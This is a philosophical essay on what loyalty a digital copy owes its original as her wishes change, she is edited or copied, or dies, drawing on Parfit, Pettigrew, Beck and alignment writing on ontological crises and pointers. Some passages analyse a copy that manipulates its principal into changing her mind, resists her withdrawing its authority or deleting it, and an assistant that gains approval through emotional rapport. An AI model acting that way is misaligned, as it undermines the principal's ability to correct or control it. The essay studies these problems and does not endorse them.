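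Mara's copy revises its beliefs when it finds the letter showing that she never meant to give away the north field, and updates them when she tells it that she now wants to keep the estate. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* adds that revision needs statements whose truth doesn't change over time, but not necessarily a static world. "Mara at thirty wanted the families to have the land" is such a statement because it specifies when she wanted it, so a fixed-aims copy only ever has to revise its beliefs about the wishes it serves.

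Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, study what happens when someone becomes aware of possibilities she had never considered. Their moviegoer wonders whether tonight's film is in French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. She may realize that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits every possibility in two. They call this *refinement*. Or she may realize that the film could be a drama, which adds a possibility. They call this *expansion*. A copy whose awareness grows in either way can keep the concepts it already has.

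Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for such cases, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If the moviegoer thought German twice as likely as French, she should still think so. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't generally require this, because she has replaced her whole space of possibilities and there is no clear line between the beliefs this affects and those it doesn't. Mara's copy might at first think she is twice as likely to give the land away as to sell it. If it then learns that employers can edit people's motives, that ratio should surely fall. Their argument is about beliefs, but it makes a general rule for carrying over values look less likely too.

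### Which of the four events are crises?

Strictly speaking, an agent has an ontological crisis only if it has replaced its model and its goal is not well defined in the new one.

A copy whose model treats wishes as variable can accept a change of mind without a crisis. The model already has a place for "what Mara wants done with the land", and the entry changes from "give it away" to "keep it". A copy that considers the plan to give the land away part of what makes her Mara can't update so easily. *Ontology identification*, an essay on AI alignment, describes a similar failure in an imaginary machine that wants to make diamonds and can consider only universes built out of classical atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, it concludes that it must be living inside a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. A copy that could not conceive of a Mara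 who wants to keep her estate might likewise decide that the woman on the phone was an impostor, which would spare it a crisis but make it serve her worse than a copy that had one.

Alteration is less clear-cut. "Mara's wishes" could mean whatever wishes are in her head, in which case the employer has simply changed them, or it could mean the wishes she came to in the ordinary way. Before the employer intervened, these were the same wishes, so the copy never needed to know which meaning it was using. *The Pointers Problem* gives a comparable example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. If an AI that saw only the separate problems were asked to get rid of depression, it would find no single thing in its model to get rid of.

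According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that "mass", as Newtonians used it, *partially referred* to both what physicists now call proper mass and what they call relativistic mass, without determinately referring to either. Similarly, after the alteration, "what Mara wants" might partially refer to the wishes she now has and partially to those she would have had if the employer had left her alone. The reference is also vague, because the employer could have changed her a little or a lot, and there is no obvious point at which her wishes stop being her own.

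After a second copying, the instruction could refer to either A or B, though it was written for one person. Each may have definite wishes. The copy's own existence proves that Mara can be copied, so a second copying is unlikely to surprise it. Its model may have allowed for one from the start, even though its utility function did not cover that case. De Blanc mentions this variant as a problem for future work. The agent has a single model but utilities for only some of its states, and it must extend them to the rest. A copy may therefore face the same translation problem without ever having been wrong about the world.

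The copy's model also allows for Mara's death, but her death leaves no present wishes to refer to, so u(Mara, now, w) has no value. The engineers might fill the gap by giving the same score to every outcome in which Mara is dead. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent whose utility is constant across some set of worlds behaves as if it were certain that those worlds were impossible. Suppose the copy thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the report of her death is false. Nothing it does can affect its score in the other 99 percent of cases, so it will act as if she were certainly alive. It might spend the estate's whole income on looking for her.

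The difference between a wrong model and a changed world matters most to the copier. Mara can foresee her death and that someone may alter her or copy her again, so she can write a clause for each, but she can't write one for a discovery she has no words to describe.

### Wishes about things nobody can see

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that problems of this kind arise because most of the things we care about are *latent variables*, which we infer from what we observe but never observe directly. Mara wants the families on her land to be secure, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her. But she sees only their faces, their letters and perhaps their accounts, so her values depend on something she can only estimate, using a model that may be wrong.

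Wentworth uses the term *pointers problem* for the resulting difficulty of working out what in the world, or in someone else's model of it, corresponds to the variables in a person's model. Sometimes nothing does, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. A helper that uses the person's own model adopts her mistakes, but if it uses a better one, the variables that her values depend on may be missing.

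Asking her to judge the results doesn't solve this. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, which the pictures mostly leave out. When a news photograph shows a mass grave, the person ranks that world low, and the AI infers that people want genocides kept out of the news.

Mara's copy starts with an advantage over Wentworth's AI, because on the first day its model of the world is the same as hers. After that, the two models develop separately. A copy that spends ten years studying farm finance may stop thinking in terms of "security" and see only debt, drought, illness and a dozen other risks, while Mara may still worry about whether the families are secure.

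One response is to find the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts this is the right aim, partly because there may be no good translation, in which case the helper should fail gracefully rather than use the best one available. Demski proposes instead to let the person's own beliefs decide what counts as tracking the truth. Someone might trust a brilliant psychiatrist more than herself to judge how depressed she is. Mara could similarly come to trust the copy's view of how the families are doing, even if the copy no longer uses her word for it. This helps less with the question of what *Mara* wants, because after an alteration or a second copying it is unclear whose trust the copy needs.

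There is also a mathematical result about when translation is sure to work. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each has a hidden variable that fully accounts for the connection between them. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whichever variable he uses. She has it exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

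- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes very close to meeting both conditions. We can find it by measuring any part of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part tell us almost nothing about a distant part. Redundancy is necessary because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable has to be recoverable from whichever he uses.

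To apply this roughly to Mara, let X₁ be the letters she writes and X₂ the way she runs the estate. While she is one woman with a steady plan, anyone could work out the plan from either, and the plan explains why the two agree. Another mind that correctly predicted both and explained their agreement would have her plan in its model in some form. Now suppose that A writes the letters and B runs the estate, and that they want different things. Nobody can work out a single plan from both, so the guarantee no longer applies. Wentworth and Lorell stress that variables like Mara's plan do not always exist.

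They also describe systems in which one part of the state stays the same for a long time while everything else gets scrambled. The lasting part links the system's early states to its late ones. A copier might try to state her instruction in terms of a part of herself that lasts in this way, such as a general concern for her tenants. But Mara made the copy because she feared that her plan for the land would not last.

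### How people cope

Wei Dai asks whether people have ontological crises. In Dai's example of such a crisis, a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house models the world with everyday objects as the basic elements. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The new model has no coins for the robot's utility function to refer to, so the program controlling the robot crashes.

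Dai thinks human values may depend just as much on a particular model. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter, and we treat pain almost as if it were a tag attached to a person, but physics has no such tags. People avoid the robot's fate because they keep the everyday model and turn to physics for particular purposes.

One reader replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it harder to eat them. Another distinguished finding out that something is not fundamental from finding out that it is not real. If Mara turns out to consist of overlapping mental states, she still exists and the copy can still serve her. The copy has a much harder problem if it decides that she never existed.

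*Ontological crisis*, a wiki entry, gives the loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world without gods is just the believer's model with the number of gods set to zero. That seems right about the model, but it doesn't seem to settle what happens to the believer's values. Demski imagines someone who tries to keep the ghosts of her ancestors happy, and who explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she could keep her values and drop the explanation, drop every value she explained this way, or try to work out which of them she would have come to hold anyway. She might not trust her first reaction, and Demski thinks she would need philosophical help.

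A copy that stopped believing in lasting persons would have much the same options. It could keep doing everything it did for Mara's sake. It could stop and care only about the land, since that concern never depended on her being a lasting person. Or it could ask which of its concerns for her it would have had without that belief.

Dai doubts that people can go on relying on the everyday model in a future where many of them have large numbers of copies or merge with other minds. A commenter on Dai's essay raises a problem with uploading, which means moving human minds onto computers. Suppose you want to give everyone's views equal weight, and somebody makes a huge number of copies of themselves. You would have to decide whether each copy gets the same weight as you. The commenter thinks many present-day values assume that nobody can divide, copy or merge human minds. Loyalty to a person seems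 to be one of these values. A servant in Mara's great-grandmother's house could promise to obey the mistress without specifying which copy of her, because there was only one.

Dai also says there may be no principled way to translate our values. Another reader replied that there are more likely to be too many solutions than none. The two-successor case supports this reply, since every value of p respects the symmetry and the old goal gives no reason to choose one over another.

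### Old aims in new words

Fixed-aims loyalty seems to avoid most of this trouble because it refers to what Mara wanted on one day in the past, and nobody can now alter, copy or kill the woman she was that day. But she had to state her aims in concepts, and concepts can also stop fitting the world.

In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks if animals have souls. If we no longer believe in souls, answering "no" is accurate but misleading, because it suggests that eating animals is fine. We could explain that the real question is about welfare and moral status, if the altruist is willing to listen. An agent with the fixed aim of never harming anything with a soul would need the same explanation, but nobody would be there to give it.

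In other cases, one concept splits into two. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes an AI assistant whose makers train it to get users' consent before it takes any important action. At the time, consent just means explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes good at building emotional rapport, and users approve things they would never have agreed to without it. Their approval no longer shows that they chose freely. The original instruction doesn't specify whether consent requires only approval or also a free choice, because the makers had no need to distinguish the two when they wrote it.

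Choosing between such meanings is partly a choice about what to value. When the diamond-making machine in *Ontology identification* learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. The essay compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we know which mental abilities chimpanzees have, redefining "person" in terms of such abilities also means deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees.

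Mara's plan could run into the same trouble. At thirty, she means to give the land to "the families who farm it", and the leaseholders work it themselves. Suppose that by the time the leases end, one leaseholder has moved to the city and runs the farm with forty copies of one hired hand. "The families who farm it" might then mean the leaseholder's family or the workers, who could count as one household or forty. The copy may know every relevant fact and remember exactly what Mara wanted, but Mara never considered this case.

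Spizzirri claims that *any* fixed statement of values will misfit the situations that an advanced AI creates. The examples show only that some statements will. The corridor agent's goal survived its change of model intact, and a copier can try to choose aims that are equally robust. Mara could list the families by name, for instance. That would settle the case of the absent leaseholder, but not what to do if someone on the list has since been copied.

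A reviewer of Wentworth's argument suggests a different protection. The agent has a rough, permanent model in which its goal makes sense. It may adopt any more detailed theory that comes with a map back to the rough model, and it uses that map to score outcomes. If the rough model were the picture of the world Mara had at thirty, the copy could learn about the forty hired hands without a crisis. But the map has to specify who counts as "the families", and two theories that differ only on that point predict the same observations, so no evidence could help the copy choose between them.

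The copy could also ask Mara. *Ontology identification* considers an AI that refers doubtful cases to its programmers, and warns that this may fail if the AI becomes unsure what in its new model counts as a programmer. As long as there is only one Mara and nobody has tampered with her, a tracking copy knows whom to ask. At forty she knows about hired copies, and she can say whom she means. Spizzirri thinks that a statement of values becomes a trap when it stops responding to the process it governs, and her answers would keep this one responsive. If she were altered or copied again, though, the copy would have to decide whom to ask.

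A fixed-aims copy could wake the state that Mara saved on the day of the scan, and it would know that she was the one to ask. But it would first have to explain ten years of history to her, and her answer might depend on how it explained them.

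## When the original changes her mind or is altered

When Mara, at thirty-eight, tells the copy to leave the land alone, it has to decide whether she is entitled to cancel an instruction she gave at thirty. The case of Parfit's Russian raises the same question.

To protect his plan, the young man in Parfit's 1973 paper signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse that consent, even if he begs for it. He says that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and see her husband as only his later self. When his ideals fade, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise. She may feel that she has obligations to two people, and that doing what her husband asks would be disloyal to the young man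 she married.

The person who received a promise can usually cancel it. Parfit considers two reasons why the husband might not be able to. The first is that something is clouding his judgment. If a smoker makes you promise never to give her cigarettes, her begging doesn't release you, because addiction distorts what she asks for. Extreme pain or temptation can have the same effect. But Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly. The second reason is that the promise included the clause "and never let me cancel this". Parfit supposes, however, that the wife shares the common view that anyone of sound mind can waive any commitment made to him, whatever its terms, and on that view the clause has no effect.

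The other ground is that the man asking is not the man she made the promise to. If a person's survival consists only of psychological connections, which can weaken, it may sometimes be better to describe a life as a series of selves, much as we divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. On that description, the young man is gone and nobody can release her from the promise, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead friend to help his children. Parfit claims only that this view of persons makes her attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

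### "You, and all your later selves"

People who fear that a promise made to them will lapse as they change can ask for different wording. Parfit suggests "I shall help you, and all your later selves", a promise that no later change of character can plausibly undermine. The Russian wants the opposite, a promise to his present self that excludes his later self.

A copier faces the same choice when she defines "Mara". She can restrict the name to the woman at the time of the scan or extend it to everyone that woman becomes. The broader definition isn't enough to produce a tracking copy, because it tells the copy to help both the thirty-year-old and the thirty-eight-year-old without a rule for whose wishes prevail when they disagree. For tracking loyalty, the copier must add that the latest self can cancel earlier selves' requests.

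Parfit finds it less clear that someone who promises "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" can bind those later selves. This doubt matters less for a copy, because its loyalty depends on whether the installed value lasts, not on whether its later selves agreed to it.

A copy of oneself may decide that it can release itself from its duty to its original. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out Marcus Singer's argument that nobody can owe themselves anything. If I owe you something, you have a right to it and can release me. If I owed it to myself, I could release myself whenever I liked, so I would not be bound. Mara's copy remembers *giving* the instruction, so it may conclude that it is the person to whom it owes its loyalty. Parfit's idea of successive selves makes this worse, since a stored copy resembles Mara at thirty more than the older Mara does.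 A copier who uses that idea to stop her older self from cancelling the plan may end up giving the copy the power to cancel it. She would need to specify who can cancel it, if anyone can.

### Simon Beck's replies

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts for the sake of argument Parfit's view of promising and finds that it undermines the example. If one self cannot bind another, the young man has no right to sign away an estate that his later self will inherit. He can give away only what he would inherit while still a socialist, and in that case he would never ask for the document back.

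Mara's position is stronger because she already owns her estate at thirty. If the older Mara is a different person, she has the land only because the younger Mara passed it on, and people who pass on property often attach conditions.

Beck points out that the wife changes too. The twenty or so years that made her husband a new self probably did the same to her, in which case the old promise no longer binds her. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his entitlement to release her, since she made the promise to the whole man and not just to the socialist in him. Beck thinks no one can say whether these cancel out. It isn't even clear that she can give the wife's consent that the document requires, because she is his widow if losing his ideals amounts to dying.

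Keeping the copy in storage answers the point about the wife, because a stored copy doesn't change. The point about the widow is harder to answer. Mara gave the copy legal authority to act for her, and if her change of heart counts as her death, that authority may have ended too. It would be odd for the copy to treat her as dead when she tries to cancel the gift but as alive when it signs in her name.

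Nineteen years later, Beck also argued in *Going Narrative* that the Russian survives. The Russian's later states of mind grew out of his earlier ones, which is enough for survival on a psychological view of identity. Beck considers the Russian's own announcement that he would not survive irrelevant.

### The older self's authority

According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Paul Schofield thinks we owe it to our future selves not to severely limit their choices, as the Russian does. The older man can legitimately demand to be left free, and the young man can't waive that demand because he doesn't yet have the point of view it comes from. Critics find this too strict, since it would seem to forbid a medicine that cures a severe illness now but has moderate side effects years later. They have a point, because the medicine makes the patient's life better on the whole. Mara can't defend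 her gift in quite the same way, because her older self bears the cost and the families get most of the benefit.

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, supposes Parfit is right that no deep fact makes me the same person as whoever will have my body in the future. She argues that I still have practical reasons to regard that person and myself as one agent. If so, the thirty-eight-year-old can cancel the plan as its author, however little she resembles the woman who made it. Having the same body also strengthens her claim against the copy's, since the copy may resemble the young Mara more closely but doesn't have to go on living Mara's life.

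This authority has limits. According to the encyclopedia entry, consent between people counts only if it is informed, voluntary and competent. The entry also cites Kanygina's argument that careless or weak-willed decisions don't release us from what we owe ourselves. A copy could reasonably ignore something Mara says in a bad week and still obey a considered instruction.

### Does the case support fixed-aims loyalty?

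The young Russian's plea shows that he wanted fixed-aims loyalty, but not that he was entitled to it, because the older man wanted the opposite just as sincerely.

The wife's reaction seems to offer some independent support. Parfit imagines her in middle age, baffled by the question of whether she loves her husband until she realizes that she loves his earlier self. Twenty years of marriage have given her grounds for this belief, and she can't adopt it at will. A copier, however, can choose what the copy believes. If Mara builds a copy that will regard her as gone once she loses interest in the tenants, the copy's certainty when that happens shows only that Mara succeeded in installing the belief.

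In a reversed version of the story, a young landowner wants to keep his peasants poor, fears that he will soften with age, and makes his wife promise never to let him give them land. At fifty he asks her to release him. It is hard to believe that she owes it to the young man to refuse, although his request had the same form as the socialist's. Tobia reports in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* that judgments of identity depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. The example is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who is usually said to have become a different man after a brain injury. People's judgments are affected by the fact that he changed for the worse. LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* suggests that the Russian case may be persuasive partly for the same reason.

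If that is right, we sympathize with the husband's earlier self because it is the better of the two. This gives little support to fixed-aims loyalty, since a copy with fixed aims would serve the cruel young landowner as faithfully as the socialist.

### Giving each self a share

Both fixed-aims and tracking loyalty let one Mara decide everything. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person's past, present and future selves should all count. Pettigrew compares the person to a corporation. The selves are its members, and whichever self is making the decision acts as chief executive. The value of an outcome w is a weighted average of what the selves think of it:

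U(w) = α₁U₁(w) + α₂U₂(w) + … , where the weights α add up to 1

The deciding self weights each of the others by how closely they are connected to her. She considers whether she has benefited from their sacrifices, how many memories and beliefs they share with her, and how similar their values are to hers.

This again requires a common unit for the two Maras' scores. Without one, Pettigrew says, we would be doing something like averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones. Suppose we have one and the scores from the earlier example still stand. At thirty, Mara gives the gift 10 and keeping the estate 2, and at thirty-eight she gives them 3 and 10.

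| Weight on Mara at 30 | Weight on Mara at 38 | Giving the land away | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

The gift scores higher whenever the younger Mara's weight is above 7/15 (about 0.47). Pettigrew thinks it is often reasonable for the deciding self to favor herself and other selves who share her values. Mara at thirty would then choose something like the first row, and Mara at thirty-eight something like the second, so each would get the outcome she prefers.

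In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew concludes that he should sign, because his older self's values are so different that they should get less weight. But the retired Fernando, using the same method, would presumably cancel the agreement if he could. This is tolerable for an ordinary person, because only one of his selves makes decisions at a time. A copy, however, gets its instructions from an earlier self of the original and acts when a later self is in charge, so the copier has to say which self's weights it should use.

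Oddly, the retired Fernando also counts for less the more he wants the money for his children, because his values are then further from the young man's. Pettigrew welcomes this, because otherwise an extreme later self could outweigh everyone else. In Mara's case, the copy would take less notice of her objection the more she minded.

The most useful part of the proposal for Mara may be its treatment of the past. Pettigrew gives the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and wanted her to go to university. Roshni may reasonably consider that wish when she decides whether to go, and Pettigrew argues that we can owe something similar to our own past selves. Suppose Mara spent her early thirties refusing good offers for the estate so that the families could have it. The older Mara is richer because of those refusals, so she has a reason to take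 the plan seriously, but the copy still doesn't have a reason to overrule her.

A copy that used fixed weights would also fail the non-interference test. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, its best option for Mara at thirty-eight is to keep the estate, which scores 7.6. If it could persuade her to score the gift at 10 again, giving the land away would score 10. It would therefore have a reason to try to change her mind even if she had no power to stop the transfer.

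### The same words, four histories

Suppose Mara at thirty-eight tells the copy, "Keep the estate." There are four versions of how she came to want this.

1. *Argument.* The tenants persuaded her that they would be better off with long, cheap leases than with the debts of ownership.
2. *Ageing.* She has got used to the income, and the tenants' troubles have come to bore her.
3. *Consented editing.* She paid a clinic to relieve a crippling sense of guilt, and her concern for the tenants went with it.
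4. *An outsider's editing.* Her employer, who hopes to buy the land later, secretly gave her the wish to hold on to it.

A loyal copy should surely follow the change in the first case and resist it in the last, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. The size of the change doesn't explain the difference, because a precise edit could alter one wish and leave all Mara's memories, habits and affections alone. By Parfit's measure, the edited Mara might be more closely connected to Mara at thirty than the Mara who has merely aged.

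The cause of the change is a better guide. In *Going Narrative*, Beck insists that a later desire is continuous with an earlier mind only if it has causal roots there, and that similar content isn't enough. Mara's new wish fails this condition because it began with the employer's edit. But if the employer had forged letters from the tenants instead, her new wish would have grown out of her own reasoning about them and would have met the condition.

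Beck's paper also describes a proposal by Marya Schechtman, who imagines other ways the Russian could have changed. He might learn that his comrades are corrupt, or decide that his socialism was well-meant but naive. He would then still feel the force of his old values, even though other things now outweighed them. Schechtman calls this *empathic access*, and thinks it marks the difference between developing and losing oneself. Beck replies by recalling being sixteen. Beck cringes at what that boy did, which requires seeing the actions as Beck's own, but has no sympathy with the values behind them. The proposal would be a poor test for a copy to use, because it would reject a Mara who had honestly changed her mind and become embarrassed by her old plan, and accept one whom the employer's technicians had edited but deliberately left fond of it.

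*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a different approach, proposing limits on how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline policy. This suits a copy that might be tempted to influence Mara, since we can ask what she would have wanted if it had kept quiet. We could extend the idea to her employer. But a good argument can also change someone's preferences a lot in an afternoon, and these limits would count that against it. The paper's main concern is shifts that leave the person worse off, and the two Maras would disagree about which shifts do.

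A copy first needs to know how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that when people's moral judgments vary over time, a system has to understand the mechanism behind a change before it can tell whether to follow it. Sometimes the original's values haven't changed at all. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed, and suspects that terror is making him act against values he still holds. Brenda, another atheist, is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and then fatally injured on the journey home. When she asks for a priest, we are much more willing to say that her values have changed. If there is time, a copy can often tell such cases apart by waiting, because panic and temptation pass.

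Perhaps the best criterion is whether Mara, before the change, would have accepted the way her wish changed. Pettigrew's Giang is a serious man who wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He could spend time with a witty friend in the hope that this changes his values. If it does, his friends have no reason to resist the result. Mara at thirty would presumably accept being persuaded by her tenants, but would not accept being secretly edited.

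Editing that the original agreed to falls in between. Mara agreed to lose her guilt, but nobody told her that she might also lose her concern for the tenants, so she didn't consent to the change that now matters. The clinic may have assured her that she would be glad she did it. Pettigrew uses an example to show why this is a poor argument. Someone choosing between a thriller and a romance will get so caught up in whichever she picks that she will be glad she chose it.

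The criterion provides no neutral way to judge the changes that come with ageing. Mara at thirty regards the slow loss of her ideals as corruption, but at thirty-eight she may call it growing up, even if she would agree with her younger self on every fact about how it happened.

A copy can resist an edit without going back to the plan Mara had at thirty. Suppose the tenants persuade her at thirty-six to keep the estate and offer long leases, and at thirty-eight her employer edits her to want to sell. A fixed-aims copy gives the land away, which she had decided against for good reasons. An ordinary tracking copy sells it. A tracking copy with a clause about tampering would use u(Mara, last day before the edit, w) and offer the leases. This clause works less well as time passes, because the altered Mara keeps learning and forming new wishes, some for good reasons, and the copy can't easily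 tell these from the wishes her employer caused.

### Review by an earlier self

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a veto by an earlier saved state, which would help the copy somewhat. After the employer's edit, the copy could wake the Mara saved on the day of the scan, show her how the altered woman now talks and behaves, and ask for her verdict. If the altered mind were digital, a veto might lead to its old motives being restored. But the original Mara has a biological brain, so a veto might only lead the copy to ignore the edited wish.

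The reviewer also needs protection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies of a mind would let attackers experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses. If the employer got hold of her saved state, it could restart her a hundred times, describe the edit differently each time, and use the most successful description in the real review.

The main objection is that this gives a person's younger self a permanent veto. The saved Mara never ages, so at seventy the original might still need the approval of a thirty-year-old who has had one afternoon to catch up on forty years. Anything that takes decades to learn would count only if someone could explain it in that afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman themselves advise against making too many specific permanent choices early on, and this veto looks like such a choice.

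Mara could save a new state every year and let the latest one do the reviewing, but a patient employer could change her in small steps. If each reviewer accepts a one-point drop in how she scores the gift, seven annual edits would take the score from 10 to 3 without any reviewer objecting. This is presumably one reason *Constructive Alignment* limits the total shift as well as the size of each step. To check the total, though, Mara would need to keep an early state for comparison, which restores some of the old veto.

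Limiting both the reviewer's task and her power would help. Bostrom and Shulman propose the procedure for mental modifications, so she need not review an honest change of mind. She could also be allowed to suspend a change for a year while someone investigates, but not to block it permanently. She would then mainly be detecting tampering, though someone else would still have to decide which changes she reviews.

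### The copier against her later self

At thirty, Mara has reason to give her copy fixed aims, because a copy that tracked her current wishes would stop caring about the families when she did. At thirty-eight, she has just as much reason to wish she had chosen differently. She may be clear-headed and well informed at both ages. People who write advance directives in case of dementia may face a related conflict, but Mara is still competent at thirty-eight.

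This makes the endorsement test hard to pass. Fixed-aims and tracking loyalty lead to different actions only if Mara's wishes have changed, and then she will usually object to the fixed-aims copy at thirty-eight. She might still approve if she wants someone to hold her to the plan when she is tempted, or is grateful afterwards that someone did. A woman who makes a copy because she distrusts her later self can't endorse tracking loyalty at thirty, but one who trusts her later self and just wants help with her affairs could endorse it at both ages. Whether a reading passes the test therefore depends partly on why she wants a copy.

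A conditional instruction would remove some of the conflict. Mara could tell the copy to follow changes that come from argument, ignore secret edits, and act on any other change only if she reaffirms it a year later. Both Maras might accept most of this. The delay would screen out changes caused by panic or temptation, but not a settled loss of interest. She would still have to decide at thirty how the copy should treat changes that come with age, and one of the two Maras would dislike that decision.

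If she decides to bind herself, she has to do more than choose the copy's values. The Russian also made sure that he couldn't revoke the document alone. The older Mara could sell the estate, withdraw the copy's authority or delete it, so the younger one would have to remove these powers in advance, and the copy would have reason to resist any attempt to get them back. She can safely keep control of a tracking copy, but anyone who wants the land can then get it by changing what she wants. The copy's obedience therefore gives her employer a reason to edit her.

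## When the original is copied again or dies

After Mara's employer edits her, the copy may not know which of her wishes to follow, but it still knows that they are all hers. Copying Mara again can leave two people who answer to her name, and her death can leave nobody who does.

"Copied again" covers two different cases. In one, Mara has another scan at thirty-eight and goes home afterwards, while the clinic starts a second copy. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar case in a 1981 book, which the blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) quotes. In Nozick's case, a machine measures your whole body and builds a duplicate that acts as you do, has your goals and seems to remember your life. Nozick concludes that you carry on living and the duplicate is someone else.

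"The original" can still refer to one person after the woman is copied again if the copier defined it by her body and not just by her memories, which both copies share. For example, "the person whose body lay in the scanner" still describes only her.

In the other case, the scan destroys Mara's brain, as mapping a brain in this detail does today, and the clinic starts two copies, A and B, from the saved file. They wake with the same memories and character, so anything Mara could have written about herself fits both equally well. A year later, A wants to give the land away and B wants to keep it.

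### Why neither successor is Mara

The best-known version of this puzzle is in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). Parfit imagines being one of three identical triplets. An accident destroys his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with Parfit's character and apparent memories. Parfit may not have survived, or he may have survived as one of them, as the other or as both.

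It is hard to believe that Parfit survived as neither recipient. People have survived losing half of their brains, so he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it is hard to see why the success of the other would change that. It is also hard to believe that he survived as only one of them, because nothing favors one over the other.

Saying that Mara survives as both A and B conflicts with the logic of identity. If A is Mara and B is Mara, then A is B, but A and B live apart and disagree about the land. Parfit imagines two such successors meeting years later for a game of tennis without recognizing each other. Calling them one person playing against himself would stretch the word "person" a long way. If the two together make up the original, it is unclear how many people would be left if they fought a duel and one died.

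Parfit concludes that these are four descriptions of the same outcome. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew all about the two new parties would have learned nothing more by hearing which was "really" the old one. Likewise, we already know everything about A and B. If we want a description, Parfit thinks the best is that neither is the original, because choosing one would be arbitrary.

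A tracking copy that serves "Mara", and takes the name to require identity, therefore has nobody left to serve. If the clinic had started only A, then A would have counted as Mara and the copy would have obeyed her. An opponent, such as her employer, could end that obedience just by getting the clinic to run the file a second time.

Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a machine destroys someone on Earth and rebuilds him on Mars. If the man on Mars is the same person only as long as he has no rival, he ceases to exist when scientists near Jupiter build another replica, although nobody around him notices any change. Bernard Williams objected that whether a future person is me can't depend on what happens to somebody else, or on any trivial fact. Parfit replies that no plausible criterion of identity meets both demands. In *Non-branching personal persistence*, Gustafsson (2018) argues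 that if persistence consists in relations that can branch, an account of it must include a clause about branching, and that previous accounts are inadequate. A copier who writes "serve Mara" also needs a clause about what the instruction means if Mara is copied again.

### Parfit, Lewis and Nozick on the land dispute

None of the three philosophers discusses loyal copies, so what follows about the land extends their views.

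Parfit's main conclusion is that relation R, not identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and Parfit would count any cause as the right kind. Identity is R plus uniqueness, and uniqueness adds little, because the existence of another successor doesn't change your relation to this one. Someone who thinks dividing is as bad as dying is like someone who refuses a drug that doubles the length of life, because dividing also gives extra years, although they run side by side.

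A and B each have the relation to Mara that an ordinary older Mara would have had. If that relation was the copy's reason to obey the older Mara, the copy now has the same reason to obey both of them. That settles what to do when they agree, but they disagree about the land. The argument also has a gap. Parfit asks what a person should care about in her own future, and it doesn't follow that other people owe her successors what they owed her.

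Parfit does suggest that a person about to divide can form *quasi-intentions*, which her successors will inherit. She could intend that one of them will travel the world and the other will stay at home. Mara could likewise decide, the night before the scan, that the successor on the first server will give the copy its instructions. But Parfit foresees trouble when the roles are unequal. If someone torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire assigns the duty to one successor, that successor will feel just as torn and will ask why he should be the one to do it. B might ask the same about giving up her say over the estate.

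The philosopher David Lewis tries to keep the common-sense view that identity matters. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he describes a person as a series of brief stages and says two people can share their early stages as two bus routes share a street. On this view, A and B were two people all along, so nobody stops existing when the clinic starts both runs. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit had objected to an earlier statement of the view. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the split. Before the split, that person wanted to survive. Someone with whom he shared a stage does survive, but Parfit asks, "isn't this the wrong person?"

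Lewis replies that a shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't want something for only one of them. Its wish to survive must therefore be plural, either the weak wish that at least one of us survives or the strong wish that all of us do. Lewis thinks the weak wish is the one that counts, because the person who lives on clearly has what matters, even though the strong wish is no better satisfied for her than for the one who died.

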